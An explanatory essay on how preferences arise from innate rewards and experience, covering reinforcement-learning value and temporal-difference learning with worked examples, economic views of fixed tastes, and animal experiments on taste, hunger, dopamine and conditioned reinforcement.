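# How preferences form from innate reward and experience

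## Reward, value, preference and context

Preference formation is the process by which an animal or person comes to favour some things over others. Psychologists, neuroscientists, economists and philosophers all study it but have different ideas about where it starts. A common starting point is the few events that a nervous system treats as good or bad without learning, such as a sweet taste or damage to the skin. A theory must then explain how experience leads from these to everything else an adult cares about.

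Many adult preferences are far removed from innate reward. Srivastava and Schrater (2015) observe in *Learning What to Want* that even an infant recognises a vaccine injection as noxious when it comes, while a typical adult has opinions about things that no biological signal marks as good or bad. Nobody is born preferring one pension plan or law to another, and no sense organ responds to the difference between pension plans, yet people have such preferences, often strong ones.

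### The terms, with a cup of juice

An innate reward, also called a primary reward, is an event that the nervous system treats as good without having learned to, such as the sweetness a child tastes when she drinks juice. An innate punishment is an event that it treats as bad without having learned to, such as the burn of scalding tea. How rewarding a drink is depends on the drinker as well as the drink. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes monkeys that were indifferent between a gamble and a safe reward larger than the gamble's average payout, so the physical amount alone did not determine what a reward was worth to them.

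Scientists also use "reward" to mean pleasure, whatever drives learning, or whatever motivates. To distinguish pleasure from motivation, they call the pleasure reaction to a reward "liking" and the motivational pull towards it "wanting". *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) attributes wanting, but not liking, to the brain's mesolimbic dopamine systems.

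Value is the learned estimate of how much reward a state or option will lead to. After a few afternoons, the sight of the cup has value for the child, and a little later the sound of the fridge door does too, though neither is sweet.

Valence is the good-or-bad quality of a single stimulus, feeling or thought, such as a pleasant taste or the unpleasant thought of an empty carton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences, by contrast, as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Psychologists sometimes mean something closer to behaviour, the extent to which an organism approaches or avoids things. Both uses fit a definition of preference as a disposition to favour one option over another, given the state of the agent and of the world. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a similar idea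 behind standard utility theory, where a preference is essentially a function from those two states to a decision. A child who takes juice over milk has a preference for juice, but we can't tell from her choice whether she finds milk unpleasant or just less pleasant than juice.

Her state is her current situation, as far as she can tell it apart from others. For example, she is thirsty and at the table with a full cup. Her state space is the set of all the situations she can tell apart. Context is anything besides the thing itself that changes whether it is good or bad. For the same juice, the context could be that she has just brushed her teeth, which makes it taste bitter, that she has already had three cups, that there is a milkshake next to it, or that the cup is her brother's and she will get in trouble for drinking it.

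### The reinforcement-learning setting

Reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to get as much reward as possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, reduces the problem to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. At time t the agent observes a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

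Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, provided it goes on acting according to some policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state):

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

There is a matching value for each action in each state, q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

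Suppose drinking the juice gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the child goes to the fridge, pours and drinks. Ignoring whatever happens afterwards, holding the full cup has a value of 10, being about to pour has a value of 9, and standing at the fridge door has a value of 8.1. Only drinking brings any reward. The 9 and 8.1 are predictions, each calculated from the value of the state after it, because the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can learn these values by averaging the returns that followed each state, or more quickly with the temporal-difference rule, which corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state.

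Sutton and Barto place reward outside the agent, even when the agent's own body computes it, because the agent cannot change it at will. The child, for example, cannot decide to find sugar bitter. The agent's ranking of states also does not determine valence. In a task with no end point, adding a constant k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to every value and leaves the ranking unchanged. An observer who knows only the ranking therefore cannot tell which outcomes are good and which are bad, and a theory that starts from preferences alone lacks this information too.

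### Why economists take preferences as given

Much of economics starts from preferences alone. Earlier economists had explained choice by pleasure, saying that a person preferred X because X gave more of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure and that social scientists should make do with rankings. The ranking became the basic notion, and utility became a number that theorists construct to fit it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and suggested defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not follow him that far. Bronk and Beckert, in *The Instability of Preferences*, describe the resulting default assumption that preferences come from outside the model, are consistent with one another, are revealed by past choices and do not depend on context.

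This assumption lets an economist model behaviour from observed choices without knowing the reasons for them. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) also defend it as a research strategy. They treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they argue, an economist who holds tastes fixed has to keep looking for the price or income that changed, rather than ending the explanation at a change in taste.

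Stigler and Becker's best example is music. Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker keep the taste constant. On their account, the listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and a stock of skill that grows as she listens. An hour of music therefore yields more appreciation at forty than at twenty, so the effective price of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it. With heroin, each use lowers the corresponding stock, so the same dose yields less euphoria. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price therefore takes more heroin but experiences less euphoria.

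This account is ingenious, but it looks a lot like a theory of learning in different terms. Experience changes what the listener gets out of an hour of music, while a basic appetite for appreciation or euphoria stays fixed. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, reward stays fixed while the values built on it change. The account does not explain which appetites are basic or how they arose.

Taking preferences as given also fails to explain why they change over time. Feeding varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, and most people remember liking things that now bore them. Without a theory of how preferences arise, modellers have to add such variation by hand. Srivastava and Schrater give the example of rising prices, which may make a poor household stop buying a product while a rich one buys early to avoid the next increase.

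Inner conflict can also make choices a poor guide to preferences. Sotala cites a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive only two, although they understand the rule. A model that infers preferences from choices would imply that these children prefer fewer treats, which seems wrong.

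People also have to extend old preferences to new things. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. To reach that answer, or any other, one would need to know what the ownership was for, and not only that people had favoured it without a height limit.

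Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, surveys economic models with habits, status and reference points, most of which add arguments to the utility function. Such a model can describe how a taste changes once someone has specified what it responds to, but it still takes a utility function as its input. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, therefore fairly complain that rational choice theory "says little about where those preferences come from".

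### The circularity, and the usual way out

Srivastava and Schrater argue that existing formal models of preference formation assume the preferences they are supposed to generate. In these models, each option already gives off a value signal, and the learner only has to separate it from noise. But if how much a person values something is already there for her to detect, her experience cannot have shaped it.

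Dropping the assumption altogether doesn't work either. If nothing has value at the start and no event counts as good or bad, then every R is zero, every return is zero, and v(s) is zero for every state however long the agent lives. The agent can learn that the fridge door opens and that juice comes out, but it has no reason to prefer getting juice to not getting it. A theory of preference formation therefore has to assume that some things are good or bad before learning, without assuming anything close to a full set of preferences.

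In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) distinguishes innate incentives, which evolution has made desirable or undesirable, from acquired incentives, which were neutral until the animal learned to value or avoid them. An animal cannot observe how its actions affect its lifetime reproductive success, so it cannot learn from that directly. Natural selection favoured animals whose nervous systems rewarded things that tended to accompany reproductive success, such as sugar, and punished things such as tissue damage. An infant's reaction to a needle therefore comes from the evolutionary history of her species, while views she forms later, such as those on pensions, can come from her own experience.

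I don't think the matter is settled, and neither do Juechems and Summerfield in *Where does value come from?* A learning program playing a video game receives its score through a separate channel, but the natural world provides no such score. The brain receives the taste of an apple as one more sensation and has to work out that it is good. They call this the reward paradox. They accept that evolution has built dedicated machinery for needs such as hunger and fatigue, but doubt that the same machinery covers the cognitive and social goals people pursue. There is also evidence that reward is not the only thing that changes preferences. In *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change*, Schonberg and Katz argue that preferences can change without external reinforcement, through mechanisms related to attention. Srivastava and Schrater avoid the circle with a model that learns from past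 choices without a value signal, so innate reward may not be the only way to break it.

### From V(x) to V(x, c)

Given a source of reward, the next question is what the learner attaches value to. The simplest answer is the option itself. V(x) denotes a value that depends only on the option x, and V(x, c) denotes one that depends on both the option and the context c.

Suppose that eight of every ten cups of juice come on ordinary afternoons, when they are worth 10 to the child, and two come just after she has brushed her teeth, when they are worth −4. Water is worth 2 at any time. A learner that keeps one number for juice arrives at the average:

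V(juice) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) = 7.2

That number is wrong on every occasion. It also makes the learner choose juice over water after toothpaste and regret it each time. A learner that keeps V(juice, afternoon) = 10 and V(juice, toothpaste) = −4 gets both cases right, and its preference between juice and water reverses when the context does. In general, V(x) is the average of V(x, c) over the contexts in which the learner has met x. If the mix of contexts shifts, say because the family starts serving juice only at bedtime, V(juice) falls and the child appears to have gone off juice, even though V(juice, c) is the same as before in each context. Some apparent changes of taste may be of this kind, which gives some support to Stigler and Becker's approach of looking for something stable underneath.

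The second variable can be dropped if the goods are described more fully. If "juice after toothpaste" counts as a different good from "juice", V(x) is enough. Philosophers and economists make similar moves for good reason, since whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter. The two notations are equivalent on paper but not for a learner. No two situations are alike in every respect, so a child who treated each one as a new good would never have any experience to draw on. She has to group her experiences of juice by whether she had just used toothpaste, and ignore the colour of the cup.

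Reinforcement learning has the same problem in defining the state. Mathematically, the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so it already contains any context that matters. But the modeller has to choose what to include, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls such choices "at present more art than science". Juechems and Summerfield use a hamburger to show how quickly the list of relevant facts grows. Its value depends on whether the eater is hungry, nervous about an exam or a committed vegetarian. A modeller can treat hunger as one more fact about the environment, but nervousness and vegetarianism are harder to treat that way.

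The claim to test is therefore that a preference is a learned function of both the thing and the situation, and that the learner has to find out which parts of the situation belong in the context c. The claim would be weakened if animals and people, having learned what something is worth, kept treating it the same way when their bodies, their surroundings or the available alternatives changed, even after experience had shown them that these changes affect its worth.

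## The signals of good and bad that animals are born with

Animals evolved to find things such as sweetness rewarding, rather than to have a single preference for leaving as many descendants as possible, because they cannot observe their own reproductive success. Rayo and Robson (2012) explain in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, which no individual could learn by counting its offspring. But only the individual knows where the food is today. If its genes make food desirable in itself, the animal can use what it knows about its surroundings to get some.

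### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give this idea an exact form. They start with a learner, a range of environments in which such learners may find themselves, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. Suppose the learner has a reward function r, and lives and learns in an environment drawn at random from the range. Its life produces a history h, with fitness F(h). The optimal reward function r* is the one that gives the highest fitness on average across the environments:

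r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The learner pursues r and never observes F, so r need not resemble F.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal living on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. Eating gave the animal a point of fitness. Drinking gave none, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

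The most obvious reward function, which rewarded eating and gave zero for everything else, did very badly. The best function gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered the reward by 0.04 per step. Every function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. Too large a penalty made the animal drink so much that it ate too little.

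Given unlimited time, the animal could have learned from food alone that it needs to drink, since its learning rule eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. The thirst penalty helps because the animal's life is short. The best reward function therefore depends on how the animal learns as well as on where it lives. It penalizes thirst because the animal needed water in every environment, but it doesn't specify which corner held the water, so each animal had to learn that for itself.

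Singh and colleagues found r* by trying every candidate, so their result doesn't show whether evolution could find something similar. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population whose members live longer and have more children if they keep their energy up. Each child inherits its parent's reward function, subject to mutation, and then learns by reinforcement. The population evolved positive rewards for food, which had not been programmed in.

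### Inborn tastes and smells

The evidence that real animals inherit such signals is strongest for taste. Newborn infants suck their lips, raise the corners of their mouths and rhythmically push out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and they grimace and wrinkle their noses when they taste something bitter (Hamada, Mikami and colleagues, 2023, *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice*). Steiner first described these faces in the early 1970s. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted the test for rats, which stick out their tongues for sucrose and gape at quinine, the bitter substance in tonic water (*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*). Chimpanzees, orangutans and horses have related reactions.

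*The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a review, reports that in the first six months infants make only three to five percent more "liking" expressions for sugar water than for plain water. More tellingly, it also reports that sugar water relieves pain well enough for clinicians to give it to infants during injections. It is less clear whether infants are born disliking sour tastes. Newborns purse their lips at them, but *The Influence of Taste Liking* cites a comparison in which infants drank as much water with citric acid as without.

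Researchers have also found brain pathways that change what an animal chooses, which matters because a facial expression could be just a reflex. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* (Fu, Minokoshi and Nakajima, 2021) describes an experiment on mice by Wang and colleagues (2018). The part of the mouse cortex that handles taste has a sweet field towards the front and a bitter field towards the back. The sweet field sends fibres to the basolateral amygdala and the bitter field to the central amygdala, which are separate parts of a deep brain structure involved in emotion. Wang and colleagues made the neurons sensitive to light so that they could switch on either pathway while a mouse drank plain water. Activating the sweet pathway made the mice lick more, and activating the bitter one made them lick less.

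*Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes a similar experiment in which mice preferred a chamber where light switched on their sweet field, though the chamber contained no sugar. Lee and colleagues bred mice in which the nerve fibres for sweet connected to cells with bitter receptors on the tongue, and the fibres for bitter connected to cells with sweet receptors. *Neuroscience of taste* reports that these mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. Whether a taste is good or bad thus depends on which nerve fibres carry the signal, and the chemical matters only because it normally activates those fibres.

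In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a region of the mouse amygdala that is necessary for inborn reactions to odours. Stimulating the front of this region caused avoidance, and stimulating the back caused attraction. The front sends signals preferentially to the medial amygdala, and the back to the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation.

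The researchers also recorded from 345 neurons in 13 mice while the animals smelled two attractive odours (one was peanut oil), two neutral ones and two repellent ones. The repellent odours did not excite mainly the front of the region, which they should have done if it worked like the taste pathways. The researchers could tell from the neurons' combined activity which odour a mouse was smelling, but the patterns for two repellent odours were no more alike than those for a repellent and an attractive one. Howe and colleagues propose that the valence emerges in the areas that receive the region's signals. Artificial stimulation shows what the wiring can do, but it does not explain how a real odour triggers the appropriate half of it. The mice also had their heads fixed during the recordings and showed no reliable attraction or avoidance, so the recordings may have missed something that happens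 when a mouse can walk away.

In *From perception to valence*, Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons in fruit flies that turn the taste of sweetness into a signal that food is good. They screened 241 genetic lines of flies for neurons that the flies would seek to activate, and found a single pair, named "fox". When sipping from one of two probes switched these neurons on, flies came to prefer that probe, even if both held only tasteless agar. They still preferred it when the researchers added bitter quinine to the agar, though they drank less as the bitterness increased. Flies with silenced fox neurons could still distinguish sugar from quinine but were less keen on the sugar.

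The fly experiments also separate a reward's effect on behaviour from its effect on learning. Pairing an odour with fox activation gave the flies a lasting attraction to the odour. Activating a different set of neurons, which command feeding, also made flies eat more, but pairing an odour with that activation did not create a lasting attraction. When Christie and colleagues blocked the dopamine neurons that receive the fox signal, the extra feeding continued but the learning disappeared. A signal can thus drive behaviour without teaching the animal to value anything, so an account of preference formation needs signals that teach.

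### How far experience can change an inborn taste

Many adults enjoy coffee and beer, so the inborn dislike of bitterness is evidently not permanent. Hamada and colleagues tested whether early exposure could change it by giving young male mice only a bitter quinine solution to drink for three weeks after weaning. Other mice drank water or a savoury umami solution. After about 20 hours without water, each mouse had 15 minutes to drink from a bottle of quinine solution and a bottle of water. The mice raised on water or umami drank much less quinine than water, while the seven raised on quinine drank as much of it as of water. Umami exposure increased the liking for umami but did not change the reaction to bitterness, so the effect was specific to the taste the mice had been exposed to.

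The quinine mice became indifferent to bitterness. Quinine may no longer taste bad to them, or it may taste as bad as ever but have gained an offsetting learned value during the three weeks when it was their only relief from thirst. For example, a taste worth −4 and a learned value of +4 would leave a mouse indifferent. A choice between two bottles cannot distinguish between these explanations, though filming the animals' faces might help. Rigoli holds that experience can dramatically change the value of innate incentives but is unlikely to erase it, which fits the second explanation better.

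Other experiments show that exposure can begin to change liking very early in life, and that it can reduce liking as well as increase it. Newborn rats more readily accept an artificial nipple that dispenses quinine if they smell a lemon odour familiar from just after birth. Ifrán, Suárez and colleagues (2018), in *Maternal Odor Exposure Modulates Acceptance of a Bitter Taste*, found a similar effect with the mother's odour. By contrast, rats that consume a lot of sugar in adolescence like it less as adults.

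Illness can turn an animal against a sweet taste entirely. *LTD at amygdalocortical synapses as a novel mechanism for hedonic learning* describes a weaker effect that needs no illness. The experimenters followed sips of sugar water with bursts of stimulation to the fibres that run from the amygdala to the taste cortex. This removed the animals' preference for sugar water over plain water. Part of what makes sugar attractive therefore seems to depend on connections that experience can alter.

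### Hunger and thirst in young rats

Even food and water, which rats need to survive, may not be innately rewarding. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, review experiments in which Changizi and colleagues found that hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously come across it while hungry. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. Similarly, Moll had observed that young rats that went hungry for the first time ate too little to make up for what they had missed, although they quickly learned to eat more.

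*The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that newly weaned rats do not look for water when dehydrated, although their bodies react to dehydration very soon after birth. Pups that the experimenters protected from dehydration were slower to develop the habit of seeking water. One pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to establish the habit.

According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, newborn rats can already lick and swallow, and dehydrated ones swallow more of a liquid placed in their mouths. They are born with the need for fluid and the reflexes for satisfying it, but they have to learn what to look for.

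Hunger and thirst may be innate punishments, and food and water may become good by ending them. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that mice avoided the activation of their hunger neurons and came to prefer flavours and places that went with a drop in these neurons' activity. Mice also avoided the activation of neurons that cause thirst. An innate punishment for thirst would be close to the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found by search. However, none of these experiments tested rat pups, so it remains a conjecture that pups learn about water this way.

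Burton and Balleine argue that even the meat in Pavlov's experiments, the textbook example of a stimulus that needs no learning, was partly a learned stimulus. In their view, a dog has to connect the look, smell and taste of meat with an internal state that responds to nutrients before meat means anything to it. Adult rats go through a similar process, called incentive learning, when they meet a familiar food in a new bodily state. If they are right, "food" is too broad a name for the innate reward. For the child with the juice, sweetness is good from the start, but she may have had to learn that juice relieves thirst.

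### Social motives and curiosity

Psychologists have proposed much longer lists of inborn motives. Abraham Maslow included safety, belonging, self-esteem, and a need for beauty and order, while Edward Deci and Richard Ryan settled on competence, relatedness and autonomy. Rigoli considers the evidence good for adding social motives and curiosity to the bodily needs. In every culture studied, very young children help others spontaneously and seek closeness and shared attention with adults. They are also drawn to novelty and surprise, even when these bring no other benefit.

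Learned motives can also be universal, so universality is only limited evidence that a motive is innate. Practically every adult rat seeks water when it is thirsty, but rats learn to do this. In every culture, adults feed, warm and comfort children from their first day, and children could learn to value their company in much the same way. Social behaviour appears early, which limits the time for such learning, but a rat pup learns to seek water from a single experience. This doesn't show that social motives are learned, but the evidence that they are innate is much weaker than the evidence that the liking for sweetness is.

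Curiosity is harder to explain as something learned through food or comfort, because a new object has by definition never accompanied either. Singh and colleagues cite a large body of findings that exploration and play do not depend on earlier pairings with bodily needs. Their second experiment shows why evolution might favour such a motive. The simulated animal lived with two boxes, and in one version food appeared in them only in the second half of its life. To eat, the animal had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped.

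The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Animals with this reward function spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. A reward for opening boxes is much narrower than a child's curiosity, and it helps only because the boxes later contain food. But the result shows that natural selection could favour an inborn reward for activities with no immediate use.

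### Whether genes can attach reward to an idea

Self-esteem and belonging involve ideas as well as sensations, and it is not obvious how genes could single out an idea. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that for the most part they can't. Signals from the senses enter the brain at predictable places, so genes can build a circuit that starts from the eye, responds to cute faces and triggers reward. But each brain builds the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person. Genes cannot specify a connection to neurons whose location depends on later learning. Turner concludes that no inborn circuit detects the thought of death and makes people afraid. The same would apply to thoughts about power, family or cheating on a partner.

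Turner uses the case of people blind from birth to argue against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone because all brains grow by the same rules. Their brains divide up functions very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

Most innate fears don't count against Turner. A mouse can smell the predator it avoids, and fairly simple circuits could detect loud noises, sudden movements and steep drops. One reader of the essay points out that researchers used to posit an inborn fear of snakes and spiders, but have since moved towards an inborn tendency to notice their shapes. On this account, the genes need to specify only a shape, and an animal that pays more attention to snakes has more chances to learn to fear them.

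Another reader objects that a crude detector can train a better one. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large thing that moves nearby, normally its mother. As it follows her, its brain learns what she looks like, and from then on it follows only her. But a chick that meets a human or a glider at the critical time will follow that instead. Turner accepts this account of imprinting but replies that it starts with something the chick can see, so the genes never had to locate a concept. That seems right, though it makes the thesis less dramatic than its title, because genes can influence what an animal values without access to the concept if a crude signal reliably leads to it.

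How much this allows depends on whether each case has a suitable signal. For family, the signal might be the face an infant sees most often. Turner could not think of any signal of being cheated that was reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

Another objection is that learning can connect concepts to bodily signals that animals are born with. Long before animals had a cortex, they had circuits that regulated hunger and responses to injury and danger, and the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what those circuits will do. The thought of an armed stranger makes the heart race because the brain has learned to connect the two. Turner doubts that anyone has shown this to work for abstract concepts, but it avoids the problem of location, because the genes do not have to specify where in the brain a concept forms.

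Genes might also specify a few features of a concept such as death, which follows severe illness and resembles dreamless sleep, and attach fear to whichever neurons best match those features. Turner grants that this could work in principle but thinks illness and sleep are themselves concepts that would be hard for genes to locate. Turner gives approaches of this kind a few percent chance of explaining much of human motivation.

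*The heritability of human values* cites evidence from behaviour genetics that people's values depend partly on their genes. Heritability shows that genetic differences contribute to differences between people, but not how. Mathematical skill is also heritable, though evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. Genes that make someone more anxious or quicker to learn from punishment would affect her values without encoding any of them.

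The evidence from rat pups gives Turner some support. If genes don't even connect thirst with the sight of water, which every rat's ancestors drank, it would be surprising if they connected fear with the abstract idea of death. The comparison isn't exact, because a pup can learn about water in one trial, while nobody can learn about death by experiencing it. But a fear of death doesn't require an inborn circuit. Small children often have to hear from others that death is bad, or that it is different from a long sleep. Someone who already cares about her friends and her plans can work out that death would take both away.

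## How reward spreads to neutral things and makes some of them ends

An inborn liking for sweetness does little to help an animal until something sweet is in its mouth. To find sweet things, the animal also has to value the events that come before them, such as the sound of a fridge door. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, is the standard mathematical account of how an animal could learn to value these events.

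### The temporal-difference rule

Suppose that a thirsty rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At each step it compares what it had expected with what it has just received and can now expect. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the rat is leaving, s′ is the state it enters, and r is the reward it receives on the way. As before, V stands for value and γ for the discount factor. The error is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The rat then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, known as the learning rate:

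V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of the tone and the light both start at 0. On the first trial, the light follows the tone. The light's value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the tone's value doesn't change. Then the juice arrives with a reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5.

On the second trial, the tone leads to a light worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the tone's value rises to 0.225. The juice is worth 0.5 more than the light, so the light's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the error after the tone is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 again.

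| Trial | Error after the tone | New value of the tone | Error after the light | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, the light's value approaches 1 and the tone's approaches 0.9. The tone gains value because the light that follows it already has some, even though juice never directly follows the tone. A bell before the tone would begin to gain value on the third trial. The rat only needs to compare each state with the next, so it doesn't have to remember the whole sequence.

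Corrections spread back to earlier cues just as slowly. If the juice doesn't come on the fourth trial, the error after the light is −0.875 and the light's value falls to about 0.44. The tone's value still rises on that trial, to about 0.62, because the light followed the tone as usual.

An older model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972) also used prediction errors, but treated each trial as a single moment, so it could not explain how value passes from a light to an earlier tone. It did explain blocking, an effect Leon Kamin found in rats. Kamin trained the rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. The model predicts the outcome by adding up the values of all the cues present. Because the first cue already predicted the outcome, no error was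 left to change the second cue's value.

### Dopamine as the prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques behaved much like δ (55 to 80 percent of those recorded, according to Dudhabhate and Costa's 2026 paper *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate.

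Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the second cue, which they normally would not. In people the evidence is less direct, because brain scanners cannot pick out dopamine neurons. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes an experiment in which some volunteers took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and others took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine's effects. The L-DOPA group had larger error signals in the ventral striatum, the region that contains the nucleus accumbens, and won more money because they chose the better option more often.

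Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. They gave mice an odour followed by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, with no natural reward. The dopamine neurons gradually began to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the stimulation did not follow. These learned responses were small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water.

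Campbell and colleagues then stimulated a group of accumbens neurons whose activity resembles a value estimate. Dopamine release followed changes in the stimulation more than its level, jumping when the stimulation began and falling when it stopped. This is roughly how the term γV(s′) − V(s) should behave. They used the shape of the response to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. Two earlier estimates from mice were 0.56 and about 0.9.

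Few researchers dispute that many dopamine neurons behave this way in simple tasks. Dudhabhate and Costa count it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But they also report that the neurons behave differently depending on which part of the brain they project to, and that the pattern is clearest in those that project to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict. A small change to the theory, making value climb more steeply near the goal, would explain the rise.

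Dopamine also seems to respond to errors unrelated to reward, which is a harder problem for the reward-only theory. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) exposed rats to pairs of neutral cues without food or drink. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens peaked at each cue, and the peaks shrank with repetition. The responses reflected how predictable a cue was, not only how new it was. The researchers conclude that dopamine signals prediction errors in general. Costa also co-wrote the 2026 review, whose authors expect researchers to improve the reward-only theory substantially or abandon it.

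The learning rate is in dispute too. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each pairing when rewards are further apart, so a few widely spaced pairings teach as much as many crowded into the same period. The worked example instead keeps α at 0.5 however far apart the trials are. The paper explains the result with retrospective learning, a rival to the prediction-error account. It proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that bursts of dopamine contribute to learning and also help produce the learned response.

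The temporal-difference rule is therefore best treated as a good first approximation of how value spreads. The evidence that value does spread comes from behaviour, so it would hold even if dopamine turned out to do something else.

### Whether an animal wants the cue for itself

Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts juice, it will work for the tone alone. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer. *The amygdala* describes the usual test. The animal gets a lever it has never used, which produces the cue without the reward, and a second lever that does nothing. If the animal learns to prefer the first lever, the cue is a conditioned reinforcer.

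This leaves open why the rat wants the tone. It may value the tone itself, or it may press because it expects juice to follow. Rigoli describes this as the difference between an end and a means. Someone who wants a train ticket only to travel will lose interest in it when the trip is cancelled. Similarly, if the tone is only a means to juice, a rat that no longer wants the juice should stop pressing for the tone.

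Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, tested this in rats with a cue for sugar water. After the rats had learned what the cue predicted, the researchers gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats still learned to press a lever for the cue.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, found the same with flavoured sugar pellets. Hungry rats learned that a 30-second cue meant three pellets. The researchers then gave one group injections that made them ill after eating, and repeated this until the rats refused the pellets. The other group got the same injections and pellets, but on different days, so they kept eating the pellets. Next, the researchers removed the food cup and introduced two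 levers or chains. One produced the food cue for a second, and the other produced a control cue. Both groups worked harder for the food cue, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups.

The experiment used only 11 rats, so it could have missed a modest effect of the illness. But the healthy rats in a second experiment showed the same result, which makes it more convincing. That experiment also included rats with damage to the amygdala, mainly its basolateral part. These rats learned to expect food after the cue as well as the others did, but they would not work for the cue. So it seems that a rat can learn that a cue predicts food without coming to value the cue.

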